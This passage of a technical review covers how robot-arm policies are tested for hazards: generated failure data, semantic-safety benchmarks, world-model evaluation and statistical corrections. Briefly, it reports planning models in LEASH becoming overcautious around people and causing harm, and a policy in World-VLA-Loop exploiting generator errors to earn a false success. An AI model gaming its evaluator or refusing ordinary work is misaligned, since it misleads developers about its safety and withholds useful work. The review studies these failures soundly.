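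The arm in these runs followed a script. In a separate test with 68 scenarios, Kim tried seven learned policies, and none completed any of the scenarios. One of the policies, a version of GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in the LIBERO simulator. Kim attributes the failures to differences between the simulators and argues that the scripted controller's perfect score rules out a fault in the test equipment. But that controller calculates its movements directly, without using camera images or converting a policy's outputs into movements, so a mistake in the images or the conversion could still explain the failures.

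The same GR00T policy never grasped an object, yet it received 49 of 100 points for deployment readiness because it was quick and hit nothing. A robot can have a low collision count because it does not reach the dangerous part of its task.

*RoboGate* only finds failures. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) proposes finding a policy's failure boundary in simulated rollouts and then training the policy on it.

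### Moving recorded failures into new scenes

Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, start from failures that have happened. A recording of a failure, the donor, supplies a movement, and a recording of a success, the host, supplies a scene. A world model then generates a video of the donor's movement in the host's scene:

1. The researchers adapt Nvidia's Cosmos world model to the robot, using successful and failed recordings. In some training examples the model predicts video from motion, and in others it predicts motion from video.
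2. Vision-language models mark when each failure begins and ends in the recordings.
3. A program pairs a donor with a host at the same step of the task. It joins the donor's movement to the host's, starting from the position of the host's arm.
4. The world model generates about three seconds of video from the host's first image and the combined movement.
5. The same labelling system records what the video shows, and people remove unusable clips.

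The last step matters because a movement that dropped one object may not drop another. In the main study, a two-armed robot picked up a reel of electronic components, passed it from one arm to the other and placed it on a stack. The researchers paired each of 27 donors with two hosts and generated two videos per pair, 108 in all. They selected 75 failure clips from these videos, of which 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one.

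Some of the remaining clips may show successes that would have been failures on a real robot, because world models tend to predict success too often. The researchers did not run the movements on a robot, so the number of false successes is unknown. These mostly don't affect their detector, which uses only the failure moments of generated clips as training targets.

They trained detectors on 66 real episodes, with and without the generated clips, and tested them on a separate recording session of 36 failures and 41 clean episodes. Average precision summarises a detector's precision across all alarm thresholds.

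| Training data | Failures detected | Clean episodes with a false alarm | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training for this task | 25 of 36 | 41 of 41 | 0.04 |
| Real, one safe moment per failure moment | 21 of 36 | 4 of 41 | 0.31 |
| Real, five safe moments per failure moment | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 | 0.41 |
| Real and 75 generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 | 0.51 |

The detector trained with generated data did better on every measure, which is encouraging, but the test was small. Even if it were no better than the strongest detector trained on real data, a split as one-sided as five false alarms to none would occur by chance about one time in 16. The five extra detections are no stronger evidence. The detector raised no false alarms in 41 clean episodes, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

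Santhosh and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. The training runs differed in their generated clips, but also in length and in their mix of safe and failing moments. People had reviewed only part of the test labels. The researchers also corrected labels and excluded recordings after looking at false alarms, although they scored every detector on the same final set.

A detector could also lower its training loss by learning what generated video looks like, because every generated moment used as a target was a failure and all the safe moments were real. The good results on real recordings show that this did not ruin the detector, but adding generated successes labeled "safe" would remove the shortcut.

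The second study covers three tasks from ViFailback, a data set of robot failures. Santhosh and colleagues trained two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to classify whole episodes as successes or failures.

| Task | Failures found, 2B model | Failures found, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object into a black box | 93.3% → 100.0% | 98.3% → 100.0% |
| Put a vial and a test tube into a rack | 53.3% → 53.3% | 43.3% → 48.3% |
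| Put a can into a drawer | 82.5% → 96.7% | 94.2% → 96.7% |

Generated data helped in five of the six cases, most clearly for the smaller model on the drawer task. The researchers chose the three tasks after an initial screening, so the gains may not be typical. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 120 failures and 15 successes per task, with all 15 successes classified correctly in every case. If that is right, the study shows little about false alarms, because a model with a false alarm rate as high as 18% could plausibly classify 15 successes without a mistake.

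In both studies, the failures are mostly missed grasps, slips and drops. FailureGen can multiply these because the robot's own movement causes them. A collision with a hand also depends on where the hand is, so somebody would have to record such an encounter first, for example with a padded dummy hand.

An alert also counted as a success if it came at any time during a failure. The detector was trained to recognise a failure in progress, so flagging a reel that was already falling counted, even though it was too late to save it.

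### Hazards of meaning

Some dangerous actions produce normal contact-sensor readings. A robot that puts bleach next to a salad may place both gently and touch nothing it shouldn't, but the action is dangerous because of what the objects are. Google DeepMind calls this semantic safety, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes it as a long tail of common-sense constraints that nobody can write down in full.

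Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks take many of these constraints from accidents. The first, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), drew on a US system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from the emergency departments of some 100 hospitals. A language model turned these reports into situations with desirable and undesirable actions. The model also made other questions harder by adding a fact that reversed the right answer. For example, the instruction "Put the bottle beside the salad" becomes unsafe when the text adds that the bottle holds bleach.

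*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to build the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. One model writes a scenario from an injury report, and another criticises it until the quality is high enough. Image and video generators then illustrate some of the scenarios. Five people judged each scenario or video, and the researchers dropped cases where the judges disagreed too much. The benchmark has 319 text scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images, each image paired with a physical limit, such as the most a robot can lift.

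The three strongest models of September 2025 recognised the likely injury in 92.3% of text scenarios on average. They were less accurate at judging whether an action would improve or worsen the situation, where the best score was 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising the risk was 40% lower on video than on text. When asked to point at objects a robot could handle within its limits, the models chose a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have since replaced all of these models, so the differences between tasks are now more informative than the scores.

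The models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for an arm moving at half a metre per second to travel nearly 40 cm.

Generated examples can also serve as training data. Jindal and colleagues trained models to reason through a robot's stated limits before answering, and these models respected the limits better than general-purpose models did. But the training and test questions resemble each other, so this is not yet evidence that a robot would behave more safely in a kitchen.

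Hospital reports are a good source of examples of accidents, but they omit near misses and most harm that develops slowly. They also contain few mistakes that only a robot would make. For example, a robot told to tidy up might pour bleach into an empty juice bottle and put the bottle back in the fridge, which hardly any adult would do.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. The benchmark tests the model that plans a robot's work and sends commands to the policy. This model has to refuse unsafe calls, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when it is unsure. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), benchmarks of this kind still do not measure how long a real robot takes to respond after a danger appears.

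In *LEASH* (2026), six planning models that controlled robots caused harm in between 9.06% and 76.92% of tests on a new benchmark. Some also became too cautious when people were present, and training on a data set full of hazards could make that overcaution worse.

### Rare events in driving

Developers of self-driving cars have generated rare events for much longer. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Shuo Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential method. Ordinary traffic simulations are inefficient because most of the driving is uneventful. This method trains the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, when these matter most. The training is called "dense" because it leaves out uneventful moments.

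The tested car then meets many more dangerous moves than it would on a road. To recover the real crash rate, the program gives each test drive *x* a weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

where P is the probability of the drive in natural traffic and Q its probability in the test. If a cut-in occurs in 1 of 10,000 natural drives and in 1 of 10 test drives, each crash after a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The calculation needs a good estimate of P, which they could base on large records of natural driving. Nobody has comparable records of how often hands enter robot workspaces, or from where.

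Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, can simulate events that its cars have rarely or never encountered. Waymo built it on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a general world model trained on a wide range of video, and adapted it to produce matching data for cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout and the other traffic, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

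The broad training is meant to fill gaps like the missing collisions in Vista. However, Waymo's announcement gives only examples and does not measure how often the generated traffic behaves like real traffic. The probability of meeting an elephant requested in a text prompt is also unknown, so a test with such a scene can reveal a weakness but cannot be used to calculate a failure rate per mile.

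### What oversampling does to a detector

Filling half a data set with hazards gives a detector plenty of examples, but its precision in a test on such data will not hold at work. Suppose it detects 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe episodes. If a share *p* of all episodes contains a hazard, the precision is

0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

The detector's precision is 95% when half the episodes contain a hazard, but 0.9% when only one in 2,000 does. At that lower rate, 100 of 200,000 episodes would contain a hazard. The detector would find 95 of them but also raise 9,995 false alarms.

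A hazard detector's precision depends on how common hazards are, whereas its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same if the hazards and the safe episodes look as they did in the test. The model that Dorofeev and colleagues tested had a precision of 99% and a recall of 69%. If a fifth of its test frames were unsafe, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would fall to about 17% if only one frame in 2,000 were unsafe.

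A detector that runs five times per second also makes 475 decisions in a 95-second episode. To keep false alarms to 5% of episodes, it could raise a false alarm on only about 0.01% of decisions if its errors were independent. Real errors cluster in time, which makes the requirement less strict, but a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate per decision would still be useless.

One remedy is to correct the detector's output. Let *s* be its estimated probability of a hazard after training on data in which half the cases are hazards. At a real rate of 1 in 2,000, the correct odds are

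*s* / (1 − *s*) × 1/1,999

so a confident score of 0.95 means a real probability of only about 0.9%.

If missing a hand is C times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should stop when the probability of a hand exceeds 1/(1 + C), which can be very low. Adding generated hazards makes hands more common in training than in use, which inflates the detector's scores. If the odds of a hand are 2,000 times higher in training, the robot should stop at scores above about 0.17 when C = 10,000 and above about 0.95 when C = 100. A developer who keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 is implicitly treating a missed hand as about 2,000 times as bad as a needless stop. These thresholds assume that the scores are accurate for the training mix and that generated hazards resemble real ones, so developers should set the final threshold using real recordings.

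Reweighting corrects the hazard frequency during training, using Feng and colleagues' formula. If hazards make up half the data but only 0.05% of real episodes, each hazard gets a weight of 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001 and each safe episode gets 0.9995/0.5 = 1.999. The detector then learns the real frequency while still training on many different hands instead of a few.

With this correction, hands again contribute almost nothing to a policy's average loss. A policy trained by behaviour cloning usually has no threshold that a developer could lower later. The developer therefore has to account for the severity of a mistake in the training weights, for example by multiplying the weight of each hand by 100. If the weight is too high, the robot may stop for shadows and gloves on the table, like the overcautious planners in *LEASH*. Including safe look-alikes in the data helps prevent this because the policy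 learns to ignore them.

The first ASIMOV benchmark weighted injuries by how often they occur, while ASIMOV-2.0 rebalanced the injury reports across diagnoses to cover rare injuries better. A score of 92% on ASIMOV-2.0 therefore does not mean that a model would recognise 92% of the dangers in an average home.

### Hazards missing from the list

Reweighting the data cannot make up for a hazard that is missing from it. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise without anything breaking, such as a camera misreading a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is low.

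The hazard-led pipeline works on known hazards, and the red team could discover new combinations only of objects and actions that somebody had put into the simulator. Developers often do not know which variations to test, so *RoboMD* trains a program to search for a policy's weak spots in a learned map of images and descriptions. That search still depends on what the map can represent. In *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that failure searches usually rely on a fixed formula for what counts as bad, so they tend to overlook the causes and variety of failures.

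FailureGen contains a small example of the problem. Its list of failures covered missed pickups, slips during pickup and drops during the handover. In the test session, the robot also dropped a reel during transport, and the researchers excluded this recording because it did not fit the list.

A developer can estimate how much a list of hazard types leaves out. Suppose a workplace has logged 200 near misses and sorted them by type, and 12 of the types occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the probability that the next near miss will be of a new type at about 12/200, or 6%. The method needs real events recorded without selection, and generated scenarios cannot replace them because a program produces only the types it already has. The estimate also ignores severity, so the missing types could include the worst ones.

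ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive data requirements from the system's safety requirements, then check whether the data meet them and analyse how gaps could lead to harm. For the robot arm, one requirement might be a minimum number of encounters with gloved hands from each side, with real and generated recordings counted separately. Robot developers can use both standards as a model, although neither was written for robot arms.

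Article 10 of the EU AI Act turns similar ideas into law for high-risk systems. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. The data must also account for the setting where people will use the system, and developers must identify gaps and plan how to close them. A training set with a hand in half its episodes overstates how often hands appear, but it may cover the different ways they appear much better than a set that matches the real rate. A developer who oversamples should document the real rates and keep a test set that reflects them.

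The rules on whether Article 10 binds the maker of a robot arm changed in 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk AI in products such as machinery were due to apply from August 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the start to August 2, 2028 for products and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk uses. Under the deal that the European Parliament and the Council announced in May 2026, the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. That AI instead falls under the Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission can add health and safety requirements for AI.

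From January 20, 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines and an outside body to examine certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The Commission's additions would extend data requirements like those in Article 10 of the AI Act to robot arms. Neither law sets a minimum number of encounters with a human hand, so manufacturers have to choose one and justify it.

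## Testing robots in generated worlds

People have to run every real trial of how a robot behaves when it encounters a hand. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work. At that pace, the 6,000 failure-free trials needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 2,000 would take 240 hours. A world model can run the same policy in generated video, so nobody has to reset the scene or risk injury. Developers can already use such tests to distinguish clearly better policies from worse ones, but the results are much weaker evidence that a dangerous failure is rare.

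### How a closed-loop test works

In a closed-loop test, the policy and the world model alternate as they do in trial-and-error training, but the policy stays fixed. Each episode starts from a photograph of a real scene, sometimes edited. At the end, a person or a vision-language model scores the video.

In a closed-loop test, each generated image influences the policy's next action. If the world model draws a cup one centimetre too far to the left, the policy reaches for it there, and the model must then generate a contact that would not have happened in reality. A simpler test replays recorded actions. Errors in the images can't change those actions, so replay is easier for a world model to get right.

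A policy usually needs joint positions as well as images, and ordinary video models don't supply them. A program can instead give the policy the positions it commanded, but this assumes the arm reached them, which is false if the arm is pressing against a table. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a world model to predict the joint positions together with the images from all cameras.

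Errors in generated video build up over long episodes. Ma and colleagues measured how far generated video drifted from real recordings over 40 seconds. Giving a small video model a memory of the first image and earlier frames reduced its squared pixel error in the last eight seconds by about 60%. Without this memory, objects changed identity and the viewpoint drifted.

The judge also makes errors. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to score generated videos from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 means that the video shows the same outcome as the real trial and 0 or 1 means that it does not. The judge gave the same score as people in 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and was at most one level off in 99.2%, which the researchers call near-perfect agreement. But being one level off can change whether the outcome is judged right or wrong, because the line falls between 1 and 2, so the judge could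 be wrong about the outcome in 0.8% to 12.2% of videos.

Automated judges are worse at assessing contact. Ma and colleagues also asked a general vision-language model to rate how realistically the robot and objects touched. Across the world models entered in a public competition, its ratings correlated slightly negatively with the human scores (−0.11). A measure of background steadiness did worse (−0.45), because a frozen video scores well on it.

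### Three uses of a generated test

A developer may want to rank policies, estimate how often one succeeds, or find situations in which one is dangerous. A ranking can still be correct despite large errors if they affect all policies alike, since adding ten points to every score leaves the order unchanged. An estimate of the success rate is reliable only if the errors cancel out or the developer knows their size. The developer can find a hazard only if the world model shows a particular event when the robot's actions would cause it, and average accuracy is a poor measure of whether it will.

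Let s be a policy's true success rate, f the share of its failures that the model shows as successes, and m the share of its successes that the model shows as failures. The policy's score in the generated world is then

g = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

Training data with few failures causes optimism bias, which inflates the scores of weak policies most because of the second term. These policies fail more often, so the model has more failures to wrongly show as successes.

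### Gemini Robotics policies in Veo

The strongest case for generated tests comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The team fine-tuned the company's video model, Veo 2, on robot recordings so that it generates video from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. The model generates all four of the robot's camera views as one tiled picture.

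The researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into a compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. Each version started from the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in Veo and on real robots. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. People scored each eight-second video as a success or a failure.

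Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and its scores rose roughly in line with the real success rates. But its scores were too low, whereas those from most other world models are too high. Choromanski and colleagues report that Veo still has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere. These faults could make a good policy fail.

A low average score does not rule out false successes. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time, and the model shows 30% of those successes as failures and 20% of the failures as successes. The policy's score is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%, which is below its true success rate.

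Choromanski and colleagues also tested unfamiliar scenes. An image editor changed the photograph from the overhead camera, for example by adding a toy, and a second version of Veo generated the matching views from the other three cameras. The researchers then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would matter least, a coloured cloth in the background more, and a new object to pick up most. The generated videos also showed why new objects were hard. The policy often reached for a familiar object instead, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

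The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. If it was calculated from only four data points, one for each kind of change, a correlation this high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The wider evidence is more convincing, because the study includes more than 1,600 real trials and the predictions also tracked differences between five versions of the policy, except with new objects, where all five did badly.

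### Searching for unsafe behaviour in Veo

The same study used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, filtered proposed scenes and instructions, keeping a case only if the scene contained a hazard, the danger depended on both the image and the instruction, and the instruction left a detail unspecified, such as which bottle to pick up. The researchers left out requests that are dangerous from the wording alone, such as pouring bleach onto a laptop, because a filter can reject those without running the policy.

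In one generated video, the policy received the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" and moved the gripper into a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. Choromanski and colleagues repeated both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. The ASIMOV benchmarks only test a model's answers to questions about danger, whereas these tests show what the policy does.

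The real tests confirmed hazards that had appeared in Veo's videos, but the study does not report how often Veo missed hazards. To measure this, the researchers would have had to also test scenes on a real robot that looked safe in the videos, or start from encounters known to go wrong on a real robot and count how many Veo reproduced. Even if Veo reproduced all of 20 such encounters, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate would be only about 86%.

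A false alarm makes the developer run one extra real test with a dummy hand, but a missed hazard gets no real test, because nobody tests a scene that looked safe. Generated tests are therefore useful for finding problems to fix, but a search that finds none does not show that the robot is safe.

These tests also give developers limited control over when events happen. Veo generates video from a starting image and the robot's movements, so a developer can put a hand into the first image but cannot directly make one reach in two seconds later. The developer might get around this by pausing the rollout, editing a later image and continuing from there, but the researchers did not test whether the model would then move the hand realistically.

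### Inflated scores

Ma and colleagues compared a policy's success rates when it responded to generated images with its rates on real robots. The four tasks included folding boxes and pouring fries into a container. World models entered in the competition often overestimated success. The researchers' own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real rates, but they still list overly optimistic predictions about failed contact as a problem to solve.

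Their headline result, a 14.9% improvement over a strong existing model, is the gain in an average of six video scores, two of which rate image quality and visual appeal. The closed-loop comparison is more relevant for a developer who wants to know how far to trust a success rate.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false successes without collecting new failures. They took recorded actions, shifted the gripper's final position and used their world model to generate videos of the result. Nobody knew what would really have happened, but people could still see when a video was impossible, for example when an object rose beside the gripper instead of in it. The researchers trained a reward model on human labels of such defects, then used its scores to train the world model by reinforcement learning. The share of altered-action videos with a defective interaction fell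 from 48.1% to 6.3%.

This reward penalises what looks wrong, so it cannot detect a plausible video with the wrong outcome, such as a grip on a bowl that looks firm but would really slip. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the cameras do not see enough, the model can generate physically wrong interactions and the reward can favour them.

They then checked whether the model reproduced the outcomes of four policies on three two-armed tasks. The reference outcomes came from the RoboTwin simulator, not a real robot, and the world models replayed actions that the policies had chosen in that simulator. The table covers 240 episodes, of which 96 succeeded and 144 failed.

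| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Average bias | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |

DreamTrue's bias is close to zero because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancel, but one in every 12 failures still looked like a success. Ctrl-World inflated scores most for policies that did badly. According to the fitted line, it would add 8.7 points to the score of a policy that always fails, but less than one point to the score of one that always succeeds.

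It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the training on altered actions. Li and colleagues did not run this test on DreamTrue before that training. DreamTrue was also trained on RoboTwin recordings, which would give it an advantage over Ctrl-World if Ctrl-World was not.

Wang and colleagues instead added failures with known outcomes. They replayed successful demonstrations in a physics simulator with the gripper slightly displaced, and kept a replay as a missed grasp if the object stayed below a set height of at most 5 cm. These simulated failures made up 10% of the data they used to adapt ProWorld to the robot and its tasks. They then ran three policies on four tasks in ProWorld. The policies chose their actions based on its output, and a vision-language model scored the videos. The researchers compared these scores with success rates from 200 real trials.

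The fitted lines imply the following scores.

| Real success rate | Score without failure data | Score with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.0% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 84.3% |

The failure data removed nearly half of the inflation in a weak policy's score, but that score was still almost twice the policy's real success rate. Strong policies were already slightly underrated, and their scores fell a little further. Some of the remaining distortion may come from noise in the real success rates, which are based on about 17 trials per policy and task. Such noise flattens a fitted line, but it affects both columns alike, so it does not explain the difference between them.

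The correlation with real success rates was 0.93 without the failure data and 0.95 with it. With 12 pairs of rates, the 95% interval around 0.95 runs from about 0.83 to 0.99, so the increase is weak evidence of improvement. More importantly, the correlation was already high without the failure data, when a policy that worked one time in ten scored 26%. Correlation measures whether scores and real success rates rise together, so a developer who needs the actual success rate has to check the gap between the two.

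In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues tested two policies on six tasks from RoboChallenge, a public service that runs policies on real robots. Most of these tasks took more than 80 rounds between policy and world model, compared with about 25 in the first study. People judged the results, and the generated scores again followed the differences between policies and tasks.

The four studies provide different kinds of evidence:

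| Study | Reference results | Policy responds to generated images | Error in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robots | Yes | Too low |
| Ma and colleagues | Real robots | Yes | Often too high for competition entries, smaller for GigaWorld-1 |
| Li and colleagues | Simulator | No | Too high for Ctrl-World, near zero on average for DreamTrue |
| Wang and colleagues | Real robots | Yes | Too high for weak policies |

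DreamTrue's figures are the most detailed, but they come from the easiest test and measure agreement with a simulator rather than with a real robot.

### How a ranking can reverse

Comparisons with real robots suggest that generated tests rank policies well when the policies differ a lot. The ranking can still be wrong if two policies fail in different ways. In the following invented example, the world model never turns a success into a failure.

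| Policy | Real failure rate | Share of failures the model shows | Failure rate in the generated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| B | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |

Policy A is better in reality, but policy B appears to fail less than half as often in the world model. This could happen if A tends to stop short of the cup while B tends to let it slip, because a slip is harder for a world model to show.

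Policy B fails 1.6 times as often as policy A, so their order reverses if the model is more than 1.6 times as likely to show a failure by A as a failure by B. MiraBench's results with altered actions suggest that world models miss many failures, but a developer cannot tell from a single average over all failure types whether a model misses one policy's failures more often than another's.

Running more generated episodes makes the problem worse. In 1,000 episodes per policy, the developer would expect to see 40 failures for A and 16 for B, a difference much larger than chance would explain. With more episodes, the developer would grow more confident in the wrong choice, because statistical tests account for random variation but not for what the model fails to reproduce.

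This reversal would barely affect a common measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Choromanski and colleagues use. To calculate it, take each policy in turn, find the other policies that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, and note the largest real difference in success rate between it and any of them. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so 0 is perfect. With only A and B, the model ranks them in the wrong order, but the MMRV is just 0.03. The study's MMRV for the different kinds of scene change was 0.06, which is good when success rates are far apart. But if two policies both succeed more than 90% of the time, the model could rank them in the wrong order and still get that value.

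Real trials could settle the matter, but they are expensive. The developer would need about 1,050 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 5% and 8%.

### Correcting scores with paired real trials

A developer can reduce that number by combining many generated episodes with a smaller number of real ones. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The developer runs *N* episodes in the generated world and also picks *n* starting scenes at random for paired tests, in which the same policy runs once in the generated world and once on the robot. Let g be the generated result and y the real one, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The corrected success rate is

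mean of g over the *N* episodes + mean of (y − g) over the *n* pairs

The first term is precise but biased, and the second estimates and removes that bias. As long as the paired scenes come from the same mix as the others, the corrected estimate is right on average even if the world model is poor.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 generated episodes. In 50 paired scenes, it succeeds 36 times in the generated world and 30 times on the robot. The average difference is (30 − 36)/50, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected success rate is 58%.

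The quality of the world model determines the uncertainty. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

Var(g)/*N* + Var(y − g)/*n*

compared with Var(y)/*n* for real trials alone. If the two results disagreed in 10 of the 50 scenes above, with eight false successes and two false failures, the 95% interval would be about 58% plus or minus 12 points. The 50 real trials alone would give 60% plus or minus 14. To match the corrected estimate without a world model, the developer would need about 61 real trials, so the generated episodes save about 18% of the work.

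*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports a similar saving with SureSim, which applies the method to robots and gives confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. In tests with two types of policy and varying objects, SureSim needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for about the same precision. It used a physics simulator, but the method works the same way with a world model.

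A more accurate world model would save more. With unlimited generated episodes and the rates of disagreement in Li and colleagues' 240 episodes, the saving would approach 33% for Ctrl-World and 60% for DreamTrue. The saving would probably be smaller on a real robot, because two real trials from the same scene can end differently and no model can predict which one will fail.

The correction also works for the reversed ranking. Policy A's generated and real results disagree in 1% of episodes, and policy B's in 6.4%. With unlimited generated episodes, the developer would need about 610 paired trials per policy instead of 1,050. Fifty pairs would not be enough, because the standard error of B's correction alone would be about 3.5 points, larger than the real gap between the policies.

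### Why the correction fails for rare hazards

Suppose the robot hits a hand in 1 of every 2,000 ordinary episodes, and the world model never shows it. The developer runs 100,000 generated episodes and 50 paired ones. There is a 97.5% chance that none of the 50 real trials includes a collision. In that case, the difference within every pair is zero, so the correction and the estimated collision rate are both zero.

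If one collision occurs in the 50 trials, the estimate jumps to 2%, which is 40 times the true rate. The method is right on average because the many estimates of zero balance the few that are much too high, but a developer who runs the study once gets either zero or an estimate of at least 2%.

The estimated uncertainty can also be misleading. If all 50 differences are zero, their measured variance is also zero, and the usual formula gives an interval with no width. An interval designed for small samples avoids this mistake, but the developer would still need as many real trials as without a world model to support a collision rate below 1 in 2,000.

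An ordinary failure appears many times in 50 paired trials, so the developer can see how often the model misses it, but a rare hazard usually doesn't appear at all.

The developer can stage the hazard repeatedly with a padded dummy hand, then estimate the collision rate in ordinary use by multiplying the share of staged hands that the robot hits by the rate at which hands ordinarily enter. If the robot hits a fifth of the hands, 60 staged encounters would include about 12 collisions, enough to measure how many of them the model reproduces. Generated encounters with other gloves, speeds and directions could then make the estimate more precise.

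The difficulty returns as the robot improves. If it hits only one hand in 100, 60 staged encounters have a 55% chance of including no collision. The paired trials would then provide little evidence about whether the model shows the remaining collisions. The result also applies only to the kinds of encounter that the developer staged, so a hand that comes from behind the dispenser needs separate trials.

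### When training and testing share a generator

If a developer uses the same world model to generate training data and test the policy, one flaw in the model can hide a failure in both. Vista, for example, made a car vanish just before a crash. A model with a similar flaw might make a person's hand disappear whenever a robot's gripper should hit it. The demonstrations it generated would then show no collisions and no robots avoiding them. When the trained policy was tested in the same model, the gripper could move through the place where the hand had been and deliver the cup, and the judge would record a success.

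Suppose, for illustration, that a generator has a 20% chance of omitting a particular hazard. The chance that the hazard is missing from both training and testing is 4% (20% × 20%) if they use generators with independent gaps, but 20% if they use the same generator. A larger test with that generator does not lower the 20%, and neither does a search with StressDream, which can only find events that the model can generate.

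Training and testing a policy in the same generator is even riskier when the policy learns by trial and error, because it may have learned to exploit the generator's errors. In World-VLA-Loop, the policy learned a useless movement on the cube task that a test in the same generator would have counted as a success.

Using a second world model reduces the risk, but it can still have the same gaps as the first. GigaWorld-1, DreamTrue and one version of ProWorld start from versions of Wan, the family of video models that DreamGen used to generate training data. All three were also trained on AgiBot World recordings. If those recordings contain no hands in the robot's way, the models have to rely on what Wan learned from other video.

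The policy and the world model can have the same gaps in their training data even if the policy never trains on generated data. Choromanski and colleagues chose ordinary test scenes that resembled the data on which both the policy and Veo had trained. That is reasonable for comparing policies, but both the policy and the simulator may fail in a situation missing from both sets of data. If the same vision-language model filters the training videos and scores the test, it can also overlook the same kinds of contact in both.

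An independent test therefore needs more than new episodes from the same system:

- **Separate evidence of what happens.** Some results have to come from real robots. A physics simulator can supply more, because its mistakes about contact are likely to differ from those of a video model.
- **Known failures.** The test system should reproduce collisions and slips recorded on the robot. These recordings must stay out of the training data for the policy, the world model and the judge.
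- **Hazards from another source.** Accident reports, near misses and a risk analysis can supply cases that the generator would not propose. Injecting faults, such as a blocked camera, can supply others.
- **Direct measurements.** A force sensor in a dummy hand records a contact that a person or a vision-language model may not see in a video.

The developer also has to repeat the real-world part of the test when the policy changes, because an improved policy can fail in new ways, as it did in RoboCoEvo. If the new policy has replaced failures that appear in the world model with slips that do not, a correction measured on the old policy will be too small, and the score will rise even if the robot has not improved.
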